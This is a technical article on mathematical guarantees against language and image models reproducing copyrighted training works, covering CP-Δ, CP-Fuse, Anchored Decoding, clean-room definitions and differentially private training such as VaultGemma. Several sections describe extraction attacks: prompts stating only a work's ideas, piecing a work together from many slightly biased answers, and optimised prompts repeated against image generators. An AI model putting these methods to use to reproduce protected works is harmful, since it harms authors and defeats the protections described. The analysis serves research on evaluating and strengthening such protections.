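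Vyas and colleagues suggest that if *k* stays well below the entropy at every token, the chance of reciting a passage must shrink exponentially with its length. They call this interpretation crude because it treats *k* as close to its average everywhere. But *k* is likely to be far above average in a memorized passage.

Suppose *q*₁ has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, while *q*₂ was not trained on it and gives each one 0.1. The smaller of the two probabilities for the correct token is 0.1. The smaller probabilities for all the other tokens sum to at most 0.01, because *q*₁ gives those tokens only 0.01 in total. After rescaling, the correct token has a probability of at least 0.1/0.11, or 91 per cent. The combined model therefore reproduces the whole passage nearly 1 per cent of the time, although *q*₂ would do so once in 10^50 tries. Over the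 passage, *k* totals about 159 bits, compared with the passage's surprisal of 166 bits under *q*₂. But one such passage in a million tokens would raise the average *k* per token by less than 0.0002 bits.

The weakness comes from rescaling after every token. The memorizing model assigns almost no probability to any continuation but its own, so rescaling gives that continuation nearly all the probability. Combining the probabilities of whole passages would avoid this, since the smaller of the two models' probabilities for the passage is 10^−50.

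### Combining models with a memory of the text so far

CP-Fuse, introduced in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024), corrects for this by adjusting the models' weights as the text is generated. It also trains two models on separate data and takes a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities at each token. But if one model assigns the text so far a much higher probability than the other does, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other. In the example above, a few tokens of the memorized passage would be enough to shift most of the weight to *q*₂, which is unlikely to continue the passage.

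To test the method under hard conditions, Abad and colleagues split a dataset into halves of 3,000 items and trained 7-billion-parameter models on each half for 50 passes, so that the models memorized it. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of training items. The table shows the length of exact matches in characters, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of outputs, for items in the first half.

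| Model | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on these items | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| Trained only on the other half | 43 | 42 | 26 |
| Geometric mean with fixed, equal weights (CP-Δ by token) | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |

CP-Fuse cut the length of the matches by a factor of 21 to 48. The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows how much a model's output overlaps with work it never saw. CP-Fuse's matches were almost the same length as that model's for stories, but still about 60 per cent longer for code. The protected models solved about as many programming problems as the unprotected ones, and their stories were equally fluent, as rated by another language model.

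The fixed-weight version did much worse on code and abstracts, as expected from the worked example. In these tests the program always chose the most probable token, so in that example it would have reproduced the passage every time. Abad and colleagues reached the same conclusions when the program chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The fixed-weight version still removed most of the copied text, though. Chen and colleagues also found that applying CP-Δ token by token reduced memorization in a test with 600 items that each appeared 40 times.

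CP-Fuse is designed to keep the divergence from both models low, but it does not let the developer set *k* in advance. It also requires that the two sets of works not overlap, and Abad and colleagues leave open what happens when they do.

Chen and colleagues estimated *k* for whole sentences by drawing samples from the protected model and averaging their log ratios. They tested this method on versions of GPT-2, a small language model, that were fine-tuned on medical abstracts and combined token by token with CP-Δ. The estimated *k* grew roughly in proportion to text length. Surprisal also grows with length, so how *k* compares with surprisal matters more than the growth itself.

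Raising the temperature, which makes token probabilities more even, lowered the estimated *k*. It also tends to make text less coherent, which limits how far a developer can raise it. The sampling method can also miss memorized passages that a model rarely recites. If a passage appears once in 10,000 outputs, a thousand samples will probably not include it, and the estimated average will then omit its very high ratio.

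### Staying close to a model trained on licensed text

A reference model trained only on licensed and public-domain text has an advantage over a split because the same model serves for every protected work, however many copies are in the main model's training data. In *Anchored Decoding* (February 2026), He, Hayase and colleagues used this idea to protect existing models without retraining them. They trained TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on openly licensed text and used it as the reference for Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

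At each token, the program takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, giving Llama as much weight as a limit on KL divergence from TinyComma allows. This budget grows by a fixed amount with each token, and the program saves any unused part for later tokens where the models disagree more. The program also looks for tokens in the prompt that Llama finds far more likely than TinyComma does, which suggests that Llama has memorized the text. The program then starts with a negative budget and relies on TinyComma until the budget recovers. He et al. added this step because copying in their tests tended to begin early in the output.

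The tests of Anchored Decoding used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and requests for biographies. Among settings that removed at least 75 per cent of the difference in copying between Llama and TinyComma, the most accurate produced biographies in which sources supported 53 per cent of the claims. The figure was 44 per cent for the best competing method and 9 per cent for TinyComma alone. CP-Fuse reached only 20 per cent, but it is designed for two equally capable models and here had to combine a strong one with a weak one. Llama took only about 1.1 times as long to run with Anchored Decoding.

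He and colleagues say that their guarantee is not a legal certification and that it depends on the reference model being free of copyrighted text. Vijayavallabh compared the guarantee's budget with the surprisal of 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each, which had a median of about 295 bits under TinyComma. At the setting Vijayavallabh attributes to He and colleagues, a 200-token response has a budget of 600 nats, or about 866 bits. This budget exceeds the surprisal of every passage tested, so the guarantee is vacuous for all of them. Tests may still show less copying at that setting, but the guarantee does not ensure it.

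Vijayavallabh also tried the method with models that had memorized the passages. Copying began when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's surprisal per token. Whenever copying occurred, the guarantee already no longer ruled it out, so the mathematics was correct. But if a developer had published only the budget, readers could not have known that it was too large to rule out copying.

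Any budget that grows with the length of the response has this difficulty, because a short passage can appear anywhere in a long answer. Vijayavallabh's alternative has a limit that does not depend on length. The program samples *n* complete drafts from the reference model, scores them by any method and returns one. It can return a particular text only if at least one draft is that text, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the reference model's probability of producing the text. The result is therefore near access-free with *k* = log₂ *n*, which is 6 bits for 64 drafts.

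The table compares the methods on a 50-token extract with a surprisal of about 231 bits, the median in Vijayavallabh's tests.

| Method | Limit for one response | Greatest permitted chance of the extract |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding, low budget | 144 bits (KL) | 0.63 |
| Anchored Decoding, He and colleagues' budget | 866 bits (KL) | 1 |
| Best of 64 drafts | 6 bits (maximum) | about 10^−68 |

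Even when Vijayavallabh used a memorizing model to select the draft to which it assigned the highest probability, the method reproduced none of 100 protected passages nearly verbatim. This result depends on the reference model. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained reference models on the passages, choosing among 64 drafts multiplied their copying by as much as seven.

The drawback is that the large model never generates any text, so selection can find the small model's best output but cannot add knowledge the small model lacks. On a set of trivia questions, selection answered 19 per cent correctly, compared with 62 per cent for Anchored Decoding. But Anchored Decoding reached 62 per cent only with a budget so large that it was simply running the larger model.

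At the low budget, with Llama 3.1 8B as the larger model, a language model judge found Anchored Decoding's text no better than the reference model's, while the best of 64 drafts was clearly better. With the sampling settings that He and colleagues used, Anchored Decoding improved on the reference model and tied with the best of 64 drafts. Generating 64 drafts on a server that runs only the reference model took about 22 times as much compute as generating one response with Anchored Decoding.

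These limits apply to one response at a time, and *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. For selection, Vijayavallabh calculates how quickly the protection could run out. Each response adds 6 bits, so the total after 38 responses is 228 bits, and one more response would push it past the surprisal of the median extract. The protection would run out that fast only if the scoring program secretly helped the user reconstruct the text piece by piece. A developer could prevent this with a scorer that has never seen protected works and ignores users' instructions, but the one such scorer Vijayavallabh tested improved the drafts much less.

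## How a near access-free model can still reproduce a work

Near access-freeness limits what a model does in one response to one prompt. But chatbot users try several prompts and build on the answers, and they often know what a book is about before they ask for something like it. Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that such a user can get a protected work word for word from a near access-free model. The two proofs show that the definition is not enough to guarantee protection. Each uses a model that Cohen designed to fail, so they leave open whether ordinary near access-free models behave this way, and Cohen says the definition may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

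### A prompt that contains only ideas

The first proof concerns CP-Δ, the method in which Vyas and colleagues train one model on each half of the data and favour outputs that are likely under both. CP-Δ accepts any way of training the two models. Cohen, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke, chose an unusual one:

1. Train an ordinary model that gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.
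2. Build a lookup table that lists each work in the data under a statement of its ideas.
3. If a prompt matches an entry in the table, return the work listed there. Otherwise, let the ordinary model answer.

Cohen's example is Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The prompt might ask for rhyming advice about making your way in life and coping with fear and loneliness. Such a prompt would contain ideas anyone may use but none of Seuss's wording.

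Suppose the book is in the first half of the data. Given that prompt, *q*₁ finds the book in its table and returns it every time. *q*₂ has no such entry, so it uses its ordinary model. Suppose this model would generate the whole book by chance with probability 2^−300. CP-Δ takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and then rescales.

| Output | *q*₁ | *q*₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
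|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book | 1 | 2^−300 | 2^−300 | 1 |
| All other texts together | 0 | 1 − 2^−300 | 0 | 0 |

The book is the only output with any probability left, so rescaling raises its probability from 2^−300 to 1, and the combined model outputs the book every time.

This does not contradict the theorem on CP-Δ, which sets a separate *k* for each prompt. The limit is log₂(1/*Z*), where *Z* is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Here *Z* is 2^−300 and *k* is 300 bits, so the theorem's upper bound on the chance of producing the book is 2^300 × 2^−300 = 1, which is no restriction. For prompts that match neither table, the two ordinary models may overlap heavily and *k* may be very small. A developer who averaged *k* over ordinary prompts could therefore report a low value for a model that reproduces its training data when prompted for it.

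The proof assumes that no other work in the data has the same ideas. If the second half listed a different book under the same entry, the two models would have no output in common and CP-Δ would produce nothing. Vyas and colleagues' other method, CP-*k*, would not print the book either. With a threshold of 20 bits, it would draw and discard the book forever, because the book is 300 bits more likely under the model it samples from than under *q*₂.

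The failure also requires *q*₁ to be almost perfectly certain. Suppose instead that *q*₁ usually recites the book but sometimes answers exactly as *q*₂ would. The formula for CP-Δ then gives these results:

| How often *q*₁ answers like *q*₂ | *k* | Chance that the combined model recites the book |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 bit | 2^−299 |
| Once in 100 answers | 6.6 bits | about 2^−293 |
| Once in 2^300 answers | 299 bits | 1/2 |
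| Never | 300 bits | 1 |

CP-Δ can suppress the book even if a model outputs it 99 times in 100, because the remaining outputs provide enough alternatives. But this result assumes combining the models' probabilities for whole texts, which is seldom practical. Combining them token by token can fail even when memorization is much weaker, as in the earlier example where *q*₁ gave each correct token a probability of 0.99.

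The theorem's limit can also become useless for models that nobody designed to fail. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) points out that memorization causes sharp probability spikes on a few tokens, which can push the measured distance between two models close to its maximum and make *k* very large.

### Many answers that each leak a little

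A developer could close this first gap by requiring the same small *k* for every prompt, as the method of choosing among a reference model's drafts does. But Cohen's second proof shows that a user can recover the entire training data with enough prompts, however small *k* is.

The reference model in this proof is a fair coin. It answers 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the prompt, so it clearly had no access to any work. The other model stores its training data as one long string of bits. When the prompt is a number, such as 57, the model biases its coin slightly towards the 57th bit. For *k* below 1,

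*P(answer matches the stored bit) = 2^k / 2*

If *k* is 0.1, the model's answer matches the true bit 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin. That probability is exactly 2^*k* times the fair coin's, so the model meets the *k*-bit limit on every prompt. The user asks for position 57 many times, takes the more common answer as the true bit, and then does the same for position 58.

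Suppose the data consist of one poem of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits. With *k* = 0.1, the user needs about 5,300 answers per bit, or about 42 million prompts in total, for a 99 per cent chance of recovering the poem without error. With *k* = 1, the coin always lands on the stored bit, so 8,000 prompts are enough. With *k* = 8, the model can return a whole character at a time, compared with eight flips of the fair coin, so the user needs 1,000 prompts.

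No single answer resembles the poem. The copy appears only when the user combines the answers, a step that near access-freeness does not cover. The user does not need to know the poem, because the prompts are just the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Cohen notes that the same trick would work with a more realistic reference model than one that answers only 0 or 1. The leaking model could slightly favour answers whose fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, matches the next stored bit, and each answer would then read like ordinary prose.

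### How the limit grows with the number of prompts

More prompts raise the chance that at least one answer contains the whole work. For *m* answers, that chance is at most *m* times the limit for one answer. More prompts also let the user piece the work together from several answers. The limit then grows much faster because the ratios for the separate answers multiply, so a limit of *k* bits per answer becomes *mk* bits for the whole conversation. This total also applies when the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers, as long as every answer meets the limit given the conversation so far.

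The table assumes that *k* is 10 bits and that a user of the reference model would obtain the work with probability 2^−300, either from any one answer or in pieces over the conversation.

| Answers | Limit on the chance that one answer contains the work | Bits for the conversation | Limit on the chance of piecing the work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^−290 | 10 | 2^−290 |
| 10 | about 2^−287 | 100 | 2^−200 |
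| 30 | about 2^−285 | 300 | 1 |
| 1 million | about 2^−270 | 10 million | 1 |

Asking for the whole text a million times still has almost no chance of reproducing it. If a user instead pieces the text together from separate answers, the limit on the chance of success no longer rules anything out after 30 answers. Copying would become likely, however, only if the model leaked the text as efficiently as the definition allows.

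Generating many answers is a bigger concern for works that the reference model might produce. If the reference model produces something similar to a short poem once in a billion tries, a *k* of 10 limits copying to about one answer in a million. Over a million independent answers, the chance of at least one copy could be as high as 64 per cent.

Under CP-Δ, *k* varies by prompt, so the total for a conversation depends on which prompts the user uses. A single prompt with *k* = 300 would use up the whole margin in the table.

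Anchored Decoding, the method from He and colleagues, starts a new budget with each prompt. At the low setting of 144 bits per response, two responses together have 288 bits, more than the 231-bit surprisal of the median extract in Vijayavallabh's tests.

A developer could cap the number of prompts, but users can share the answers they receive. Vijayavallabh notes that the cap would have to cover everyone who might share answers. If a service chooses among 64 drafts using a scoring program that can't be trusted, the limit of 38 responses would apply to all its users combined, which few operators of public services would accept.

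The limit in near access-freeness at least grows at a known rate. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies a related requirement, that a model credit a source when its output depends on it. A model can meet the strictest version of this requirement for every token and still have no guarantee for the complete text.

### Tainted training

Cohen calls a training method *tainted* if some fixed procedure can extract works from any model the method produces. The procedure receives only a work's ideas and access to the trained model, and must have a more than 99 per cent chance of outputting something substantially similar to a work in the dataset. This must hold for every possible dataset and every work in it.

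The definition fixes the procedure before anyone chooses the data. No procedure can contain the text of every work that might later be in a dataset, so the protected expression must come from the model. By contrast, a user who pastes a poem into a prompt and asks the model to print it has supplied the expression.

Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted. The procedure for reproducing the work is to submit the ideas as a prompt to the lookup table, or to ask the biased-coin model for each position in turn.

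A developer who ignores the data and always releases the same model does not meet the definition. Suppose two novels express the same ideas so differently that no text could be substantially similar to both, and one dataset contains only the first novel while another contains only the second. The procedure receives the same ideas and the same model in both cases, so its output cannot be substantially similar to the novel in the dataset more than 99 per cent of the time in both.

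Cohen argues that any sound definition of copyright protection must exclude tainted training. Otherwise a developer could certify a model that outputs protected text for users who asked only for unprotected ideas and may not recognise it. Near access-freeness fails this requirement for every *k* above zero.

A small *k* would be little help in court once a copy had appeared, because the work was in the training data and access would not be in doubt. Cohen agrees with Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann that it is no defence to say one would have copied the work from somewhere else. Near access-freeness can therefore protect people only by making copies rare, but tainted training makes copies almost certain.

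### The VA3 experiments

Before Cohen's proofs, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) reported experiments in *VA3* in which copies got past a version of CP-*k*. They split two small collections in half, one of Pokémon pictures and one of pictures from the web, and fine-tuned a separate Stable Diffusion image generator on each half. For each of five target pictures per collection, they added enough copies to one half to make up 1 per cent of it.

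For each picture, the unprotected generator used one of the two models, selected at random. The filter then kept the 5 per cent of Pokémon pictures and 10 per cent of web pictures with the lowest log ratios. A picture counted as a copy if an automatic detector flagged it. In the repeated tests, Li and colleagues generated 100 Pokémon pictures or 500 web pictures and selected the one most similar to the target. The table shows the share of accepted pictures that were copies.

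| Collection and prompt | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, original caption | 0.40% | 13.64% |
| Pokémon, optimised prompt | 8.52% | 77.36% |
| Web, original caption | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Web, optimised prompt | 2.64% | 56.12% |

Li and colleagues also calculate that if each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, about 459 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. The measured rates rose more slowly than this arithmetic predicts. If every attempt had an 8.52 per cent chance, success would be almost certain within 100 attempts. The measured increase was probably slower because the averages combine pictures that were easy to reproduce with others that were much harder. Repetition did not help with the original captions of the web pictures, where the rate for a single attempt was zero.

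Cohen considers the rates for single attempts more important than the increase. Some copies passed the filter even though the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects. Cohen suspects that, as with the lookup table, one model reproduced the picture so reliably that the copy passed the comparison with the other model.

But Cohen has reservations about how Li and colleagues implemented the algorithm. CP-*k* sets a threshold in bits and rejects everything above it. Li and colleagues instead fixed the share of pictures to keep, so their threshold varied with the prompt and the theorem on CP-*k* does not directly apply. A fixed share could force the filter to accept copies when a prompt produces little else, but that does not seem to have happened with the Pokémon pictures. Before filtering, copies made up 47 per cent of the output for the original captions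 and 13 per cent for the optimised prompts, so the filter had plenty of other pictures to keep.

Cohen also objects to the assumed attacker, who knows the target and is trying to reproduce it. Such a person could simply supply the work, and any infringement would then be the user's fault. The experiments avoid this problem because their prompts are short. The experiments also do not test a model with one small *k* for all prompts. Cohen still regards the results as strong evidence that CP-*k* has weaknesses. They are poor evidence of how often ordinary users would receive copies, because the targets appeared many times in small training sets and optimising the prompts required full access to the models.

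### Including the user in the definition

To repair the definition, Cohen includes the user's whole interaction with the model. The user starts with some outside knowledge *a*, sends any number of prompts, may choose each one in light of the earlier answers, and finishes with a work *w*. The quantity to limit is

*τ(w; a) = P(the user finishes with w, having started with knowledge a)*

The probability accounts for randomness in training, in the model's answers and in the user's behaviour. In the lookup table example, *a* is the statement of the book's ideas. In the biased coin example, *w* is the poem the user assembles from thousands of answers. The formula also covers a user who rewrites or combines the model's outputs by hand.

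Anyone who owns a novel can type it out without using the model, so no definition can keep the chance of copying low for every user. A definition must therefore specify which users it protects. Clean-room protection covers users who would rarely copy a work if they used a model trained without that work.

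## Differential privacy and clean-room copyright protection

Clean rooms began as a way to write compatible software without copying the original. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* describes how companies cloned the BIOS, the program that starts an IBM personal computer and runs its basic functions. One team studied IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. A second team, which had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the specification. A lawyer generally checks that such a specification describes only functions, which copyright does not protect. Programmers who have never seen the original cannot copy its expression, even unconsciously. A court found that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years before and copied unconsciously.

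A clean room can also provide evidence after a dispute has begun. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the instructions embedded in its 8086 and 8088 chips. An engineer who had seen neither company's code then wrote his own for the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that NEC called the result very similar to Intel's code, while Intel saw significant differences. Close similarity would suggest that the hardware left little choice in how to write the code. NEC won in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. The engineer's code was a single sample of what someone without access would write, whereas Cohen's definition uses the probabilities of all such samples.

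A generative model may have seen the original code even if the programmer using it has not. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, released a complete rewrite under a more permissive licence. He wrote it with Claude, starting from an empty folder. Mark Pilgrim, the library's original author, objected that this was not a clean-room implementation. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well, but cited a plagiarism detector that found at most 1.29 per cent similarity to the previous release (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

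Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation into another programming language would also get a low similarity score, yet most people would call it derived from the original. Willison, however, quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the old licence and knew of nobody who had identified protected expression carried over into the rewrite. But Claude had very likely trained on chardet, so even a programmer who had never seen the library would not have been working in a clean room when using it.

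### Putting the model in the clean room

Cohen's solution is to imagine retraining the model. The first step is to decide which training items give access to a work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* represents this with a copyright dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each work to every work that *stems from* it, such as a translation, a sequel or a parody. Every work also stems from itself. The law determines where the arrows go, and the resulting graph is an input to the mathematics.

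For a copyrighted work *c*, delete every item that stems from *c* from the training data and train again in the same way. Then let the same user, with the same outside knowledge *a*, work with the new model. For any set *E* of finished works, this gives two probabilities:

*τ(E; a) = P(the user's finished work is in E, using the real model)*

*τ₋c(E; a) = P(the user's finished work is in E, using the model trained without c)*

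Suppose a user is writing a picture book about a mischievous cat. The first formula can give the chance that her book ends up substantially similar to *The Cat in the Hat*. The second gives what that chance would have been if the training data had contained neither that book nor anything derived from it.

A user is *β-blameless* if, for every choice of *c* and whatever she knows, her chance of copying in the clean room is at most β. Copying here means that her final output is substantially similar to *c*, or to any other copyrighted work that nothing in the training data stems from. A training procedure is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user's chance of copying any copyrighted work with the real model is at most κ.

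β measures how careful the user is, and κ is her risk. Someone who pastes in a poem and asks for a copy would get one in the clean room too, so she is not blameless and the definition does not cover her. The model trained without *c* is a reference model, as in near access-freeness.

The definition also excludes tainted training, such as the lookup table that returns a book when a prompt states the book's ideas. Suppose an author could have expressed those ideas in a million ways, and no text is substantially similar to more than one of them. In the clean room, a user who knows only the ideas can match at most one version at a time, so her chances of matching the different versions add up to at most 1. For at least one version, her chance is therefore at most one in a million. If the training data contains that version, she is blameless with β at one in a million, but the real model gives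 her the book every time. Cohen proves the general result assuming that enough ideas have enough dissimilar expressions.

### The theorem

Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if the dataset is *golden*, meaning that at most one item stems from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It could include many parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright. Licences make no difference, so a dataset with ten licensed translations of a copyrighted novel is not golden.

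A golden dataset usually stays golden over time. When a copyright expires, there is one fewer work to check, and nothing already in the dataset can stem from a work written later. A dataset can lose its golden status only if the law changes to extend copyright to a new class of existing works.

Let *N* be the number of copyrighted works from which some item in the data stems. If the dataset is golden and training is (ε, δ)-differentially private for the addition or removal of one item, then training is (κ, β)-clean with

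*κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ*

The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider the copyrighted works from which nothing in the data stems. Removing one of them leaves the data unchanged, so the real model and the clean-room model have the same distribution. The chance that a blameless user copies any of these works is therefore at most β.
2. Consider one of the other *N* works. Because the dataset is golden, removing this work deletes exactly one item. Differential privacy limits the effect of that deletion on the trained model, and therefore on anything the user does with the model. Her chance of copying this work is at most *e*^ε × β + δ.
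3. Add the limits for all *N* works to the β from the first step.

The number of prompts does not appear in the formula, because differential privacy limits what the whole trained model can reveal about one item. The user therefore cannot get around the limit by prompting again, as she can with near access-freeness. More prompts may still raise her β, since they give her more chances to match someone's expression by accident.

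### The care required of users

Cohen illustrates the theorem with two users of a model with ε = 5 and *N* = 200,000. Stephen King, writing his next bestseller, accepts a risk κ of one in a billion, while an ordinary person writing a wedding toast accepts one in ten. If δ is negligible, β must be κ divided by *e*^5 × *N* + 1, which is about 29.7 million. King therefore needs a β of about 3 × 10^−17, and the toast writer needs about 3 × 10^−9.

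Cohen's paper gives β values of about 10^−15 and 10^−6, which do not follow from its formula. With a β of 10^−15, King's limit would be 3 × 10^−8, thirty times the risk he accepts. With a β of 10^−6, the toast writer's limit would be about 30, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10^−6 or 10^−9. By the corrected figures, even the wedding toast needs a β close to 10^−9, and King's novel needs one far smaller. The table shows how the requirement changes with ε and *N*, again with negligible δ.

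| ε | *N* | β needed for a risk of 1 in 10 | β needed for a risk of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 3.4 × 10^−9 | 3.4 × 10^−17 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 1.8 × 10^−7 | 1.8 × 10^−15 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 3.4 × 10^−8 | 3.4 × 10^−16 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1.8 × 10^−6 | 1.8 × 10^−14 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.4 × 10^−5 | 3.4 × 10^−13 |

The last row reflects an improvement Cohen suggests. The proof adds up the risk of copying each work in the data, however remote, which Cohen calls unreasonably pessimistic. For example, a photorealistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 20 works have ideas close to the user's project, counting those 20 may be enough.

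The other term, *N* × δ, can also make the limit vacuous. With 200,000 works and a δ of 10^−5, a common value in fine-tuning experiments, it equals 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing, however careful the user is. To meet King's target, δ would have to be below 5 × 10^−15.

### Several items from one work

If two items stem from a novel, a developer must delete both to reach the clean room. Each deletion can change a probability by a factor of *e*^ε, so the two together can change it by *e*^2ε. This is called group privacy. For *m* items the factor is *e*^mε, and δ grows to

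*δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(m−1)ε)*

The limit weakens very quickly. The table assumes that ε = 5, δ = 0, and the user would copy one particular work once in a billion tries in the clean room.

| Items that stem from the work | Factor | Limit on the chance of copying it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 0.00000015 |
| 2 | 22,026 | 0.000022 |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 485 million | 0.49 |
| 5 | 72 billion | none (the formula gives 72) |

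For a bestseller that ten thousand web pages quote at length, the factor is *e*^50,000, a number with more than 21,000 digits. To reduce the factor back to 148, the developer would need an ε of 0.0005. The guarantee still protects other works in the dataset if only one item stems from each. But it fails to cover the most quoted works, which are also the ones a model is most likely to memorize.

A model may not copy an item even when the formal limit is vacuous. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with repeated email addresses and phone numbers. At each step, DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, clips each item's adjustment to cap its influence at a fixed amount, then adds random noise to the total. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with neither measure, with clipping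 alone, and with both at ε = 5.

The training data contained 800 addresses and numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The researchers gave each model the text before each one and checked whether the model produced it. Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B produced at least half of those that had appeared ten times. With clipping alone, Llama reached that level at 50 repetitions and Gemma at 20. With clipping and noise, no model produced any of them, however often they were repeated, although the group-privacy factor at 50 repetitions is *e*^250.

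The experiment therefore found much better protection than the theorem guarantees. But it used only 80 addresses and phone numbers at the highest frequency, so a true rate of nearly 4 per cent per model could still have produced no hits. A phone number is also very different from a novel, whose characters and plot a model can reproduce without repeating a sentence.

### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

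Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the text a model learned from during pretraining. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start. It was then the largest open model trained this way. Its training data was 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10.

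To keep the noise from overwhelming what the model learned, Google averaged about 518,000 pieces of text at each of 100,000 training steps. The resulting model is still much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, its non-private counterpart, and performs roughly like GPT-2, released in 2019. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which the models wrote encyclopedia articles and another language model checked the claims. All figures are percentages.

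| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

The gap is largest on trivia, which requires a model to remember particular facts. Ramesh and colleagues also trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. Copyright doesn't protect facts, but differential privacy limits what a model learns from both the facts in an item and their expression. A developer who uses it to avoid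 copying a novelist's sentences therefore also loses information that the law would let the model keep.

The protection worked in Google's own test. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million excerpts from the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens of each, and compared its output with the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed up to 10 per cent of the text to differ, whereas every non-private Gemma model had a detectable rate. With a million samples, a rate above about three in a million would probably have produced at least one match. The test used only one way of prompting and looked only for nearly verbatim text.

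No larger successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In autumn 2026, Noor et al. and Ramesh et al. still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining. Google has meanwhile worked on private fine-tuning, which Sinha, McKenna and colleagues discussed in a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

### Why a guarantee per sequence is not one per book

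VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences, each protected separately. The guarantee therefore limits the novel's effect on the probability of an output to a factor of *e*^254, or about 10^110, compared with *e*^2, or 7.4, for a single sequence. Google also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. Seven copies of the novel would raise the factor to about 10^772.

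The δ term becomes too large to be useful even sooner. The group-privacy formula gives a δ of 0.46 for 12 sequences and above 1 for 13, so it sets no limit for a text of more than about 10,000 words, the length of a long short story. A finer analysis of the training noise might give a better limit, but the published guarantee covers only single sequences.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain information about. The guarantee therefore works well for a striking sentence that appears once in a novel, provided nobody quotes it elsewhere. It does little to stop the model from learning the novel's main characters and plot, because they run through all 127 sequences. If the novel has thick copyright protection,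 copying those elements may be enough to infringe.

A developer could protect a larger unit than a single training item. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that most papers on private synthetic text do not discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. It recommends protecting everything from one user where the data records who wrote what. For copyright, the developer would protect all the items that stem from one work. Cohen's proof would then apply with the original ε even if the data were not golden, because removing a work would count as one change. But the developer would still have to know which items stem from which works, and limiting the influence of a group of items would require adding more noise or learning less from each item.

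### Meeting the conditions in practice

Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough for pretraining is hopeless. Removing duplicates is not enough, because two items with no sentence in common may both be based on the same film. An expert could plausibly judge any one pair of items, but 30,000 items make 450 million pairs, so software would have to select the pairs worth checking. Developers could also commission new works whose sources they know, or license data from a supplier who records the dependencies and pays if the records are wrong.

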